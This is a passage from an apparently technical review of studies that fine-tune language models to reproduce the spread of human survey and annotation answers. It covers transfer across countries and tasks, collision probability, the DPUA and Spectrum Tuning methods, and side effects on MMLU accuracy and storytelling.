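| Model | Untuned | Fine-tuned, random country in the prompt | Fine-tuned, correct country |
|---|---|---|---|
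| Llama 3 8B, base version | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.812 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.749 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.819 |

The fine-tuned models kept between 47 and 82 percent of their improvement when the prompt named a random country. That part of the improvement comes from something that applies across countries, such as hedging or information about how people in most places answer a question, and the rest depends on the country. Cao and colleagues also found that every model's predictions varied less between countries than people's answers did.

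Predicting answers to new questions was much harder than predicting answers from new countries. For African countries that were not in the training data, the instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.881 on questions it had trained on and 0.783 on new ones. On new questions about the training countries, fine-tuning raised its score from 0.585 to 0.777. The base version of Llama scored 0.749 on the same questions without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning improved that by only 0.021. Much of the instruction-tuned version's gain therefore probably came from undoing the overconfidence that instruction tuning had introduced.

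### How much data each kind of learning needs

A model should need less data to learn how widely to spread its answers than to learn how opinion differs from question to question. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the spread alone. They used the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical:

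C(p) = Σᵢ pᵢ²

The distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has a collision probability of 0.46. Dividing the model's collision probability by people's gives 1 when the two sets of answers are equally spread out, and more than 1 when the model's answers are more concentrated than people's.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models on individual people's answers from three surveys, including the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Before training, the median ratio for three of the models was between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 answers, all four models were within 10 percent of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer answers could move a model away from the human level. One model that started near that level rose to a ratio of 2.2 on the General Social Survey before it recovered.

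Like entropy, the collision probability does not depend on which answers people choose. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the link runs in one direction:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √D(p‖q)

If a model has a low KL divergence from people's answers, its answers must have nearly the same spread, but it can match the spread and still favor different answers than people do.

Suh and colleagues' models needed far more data to match the answers themselves. Training on a quarter of SubPOP, about 17,000 distributions, gave 72 to 78 percent of the improvement from the full set, and the fit was still improving at the full size. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce the distance for one model from 0.096 to 0.07, still more than twice the sampling limit. The studies used different models and measures, but their results are consistent with models learning the general level of uncertainty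 first and the differences between questions more slowly.

Smaller samples may still be useful when the target is a single survey. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a small pilot sample from a survey on COVID-19 misinformation to predict the answers of a broader population. Fine-tuning gave a balanced match to the overall distributions, individual answers and relationships between variables, but it worked better for some parts of the sample than others.

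### New tasks

Transfer between tasks is a harder test, because the model has to answer a different kind of question about a different kind of text. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) covers three binary tasks: whether a comment expresses a positive or a negative emotion, whether a reply is sarcastic, and whether a post is offensive. About three to six people labeled each text.

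Their method, DPUA, makes the model write a label, a short explanation and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. If the model answers "offensive" with a confidence of 0.75, the researchers treat this as a 75/25 distribution. Training has two phases:

1. **Learning from examples.** The model learns to reproduce the majority label, a reference explanation written by GPT-4o, and a confidence score. The label has more weight in the loss when people agree, and the explanation has more weight when they disagree. For a unanimous text, the weights are 0.6 for the label and 0.01 for the explanation. For an even split, they are 0.1 and 0.06.
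2. **Learning from rewards.** The model writes several responses to each text, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. One part of the reward is another model's rating of the explanation. The other is 1 minus the gap between the model's distribution and people's. If 60 percent of people call a post offensive, "offensive, 0.75" earns 0.85 for this part and "offensive, 0.95" earns 0.65.

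The researchers then tested the trained models on other tasks without further training. The table shows the results for Qwen-3 8B. The error is the average gap between the model's probability for a label and the share of people who chose it. The correlation is between the same two quantities.

| Training task | Test task | Accuracy | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sarcasm | 48.5% | 0.423 | 0.344 |
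| Emotion | Sarcasm | 56.3% | 0.301 | 0.356 |
| Offensiveness | Sarcasm | 74.9% | 0.265 | 0.348 |
| Sarcasm | Sarcasm | 85.6% | 0.146 | 0.705 |
| None | Offensiveness | 67.5% | 0.269 | 0.577 |
| Emotion | Offensiveness | 71.1% | 0.244 | 0.599 |
| Sarcasm | Offensiveness | 76.4% | 0.228 | 0.532 |
| Offensiveness | Offensiveness | 83.6% | 0.160 | 0.749 |

Accuracy rose in all four transfers, with the largest gain from offensiveness to sarcasm. But about 75 percent of the replies in the sarcasm dataset are not sarcastic, so a model that always answered "not sarcastic" would be about as accurate as the transferred one. Most posts in the offensiveness dataset are also not offensive. Training on either task may therefore have made the model answer "no" more often, which would raise its accuracy on the other.

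The uncertainty results are weaker. The error fell in every case, and Lu and colleagues conclude that DPUA learns patterns of uncertainty that transfer between tasks. But neither transferred model did better on sarcasm than a model that predicted a 50/50 split for every reply. That model would have an error of about 0.26, because on average 76 percent of people chose the majority label in the sarcasm dataset. Fine-tuning on ordinary majority labels for offensiveness also reduced the error on sarcasm to 0.297, so most of that improvement did not require information about disagreement.

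The offensiveness results are better evidence of real transfer. Answering 50/50 would give an error of about 0.33. Both transferred models had clearly lower errors, but so did the untuned model.

The correlations barely changed, and when the model was trained on sarcasm and tested on offensiveness, the correlation fell below the untuned model's. Training on the test task itself raised the correlation far more. The correlation also depends both on choosing the right label and on being uncertain about the right texts, and Lu and colleagues don't report an entropy correlation, which would separate the two. A general shift in the model's confidence and in how often it outputs "no" therefore fits the results better than knowledge of what people disagree about.

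Training on many tasks at once may transfer better. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained models on tasks from a collection of more than 40 data sources, including opinions, personal preferences and random numbers. Each training example describes a task and lists several answers, often from the same person, and the model learns to predict each answer from the ones before it. They tested the models on tasks from sources not used in training.

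After Spectrum Tuning, the models predicted answers with a lower loss than the original pretrained models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy improved in three, fell in two and did not change significantly in ten, so the training mainly improved the probabilities rather than the models' top answers. For example, when Gemma 3 12B predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, its loss was 1.50 after pretraining, 4.10 after instruction tuning and 1.36 after Spectrum Tuning, while its accuracy stayed between 40 and 43 percent. The probabilities could have improved because the models' overall level of confidence was more suitable or because the models better distinguished uncertain questions from certain ones. A temperature-matched comparison would help separate these two explanations.

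### Effects on other abilities

Fine-tuning on response distributions can also change how a model handles questions with a right answer. Jo tested this with MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. After training on OpinionQA, the model was less accurate and had higher entropy on almost all of the 15 subjects that Jo shows. The higher entropy fits the hedging explanation, since the model became less certain even where opinion is irrelevant. But hedging cannot be the whole effect, because a higher temperature would not change which answer is most likely, and so would not change accuracy.

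Jo suggests that the damage occurred because both datasets use lettered answers. If so, adding factual questions with hard labels to the training data might help, though Jo did not try this. Wei and colleagues did something similar when they mixed ordinary digits with ambiguous ones.

Jo also fine-tuned the model on questions from *Family Feud*, which about 100 people had each answered briefly in their own words. An answer such as "umbrella" can take several tokens, so the model learned the proportions one token at a time, such as how often people's answers start with "um" and then how often "um" continues with "brella". Jo then generated 100 answers per question and grouped those with similar meanings. The average total variation distance from people's answers fell from about 0.74 to 0.67 on new questions. The share of questions for which the model produced none of the human answers fell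 from about 30 to 20 percent.

This training had the opposite effect on MMLU, where accuracy rose and entropy fell. Jo tentatively suggests that *Family Feud* contains everyday knowledge that helps with factual questions, but no experiment tests this.

The *Family Feud* model became worse at telling stories and jokes. It cut off about a third of its stories early and often gave only the first line of a joke, such as "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" The OpinionQA model showed no visible change on the same prompts. The *Family Feud* model may have learned mainly to stop early. It was trained on answers of a few words, each followed by a marker that ends the response, and its replies to other prompts also became shorter. Jo describes the effect as a loss of creative ability, but the model's jokes were more varied than before. Blocking the end marker for the first few dozen tokens would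 show whether the model can still write a punchline.
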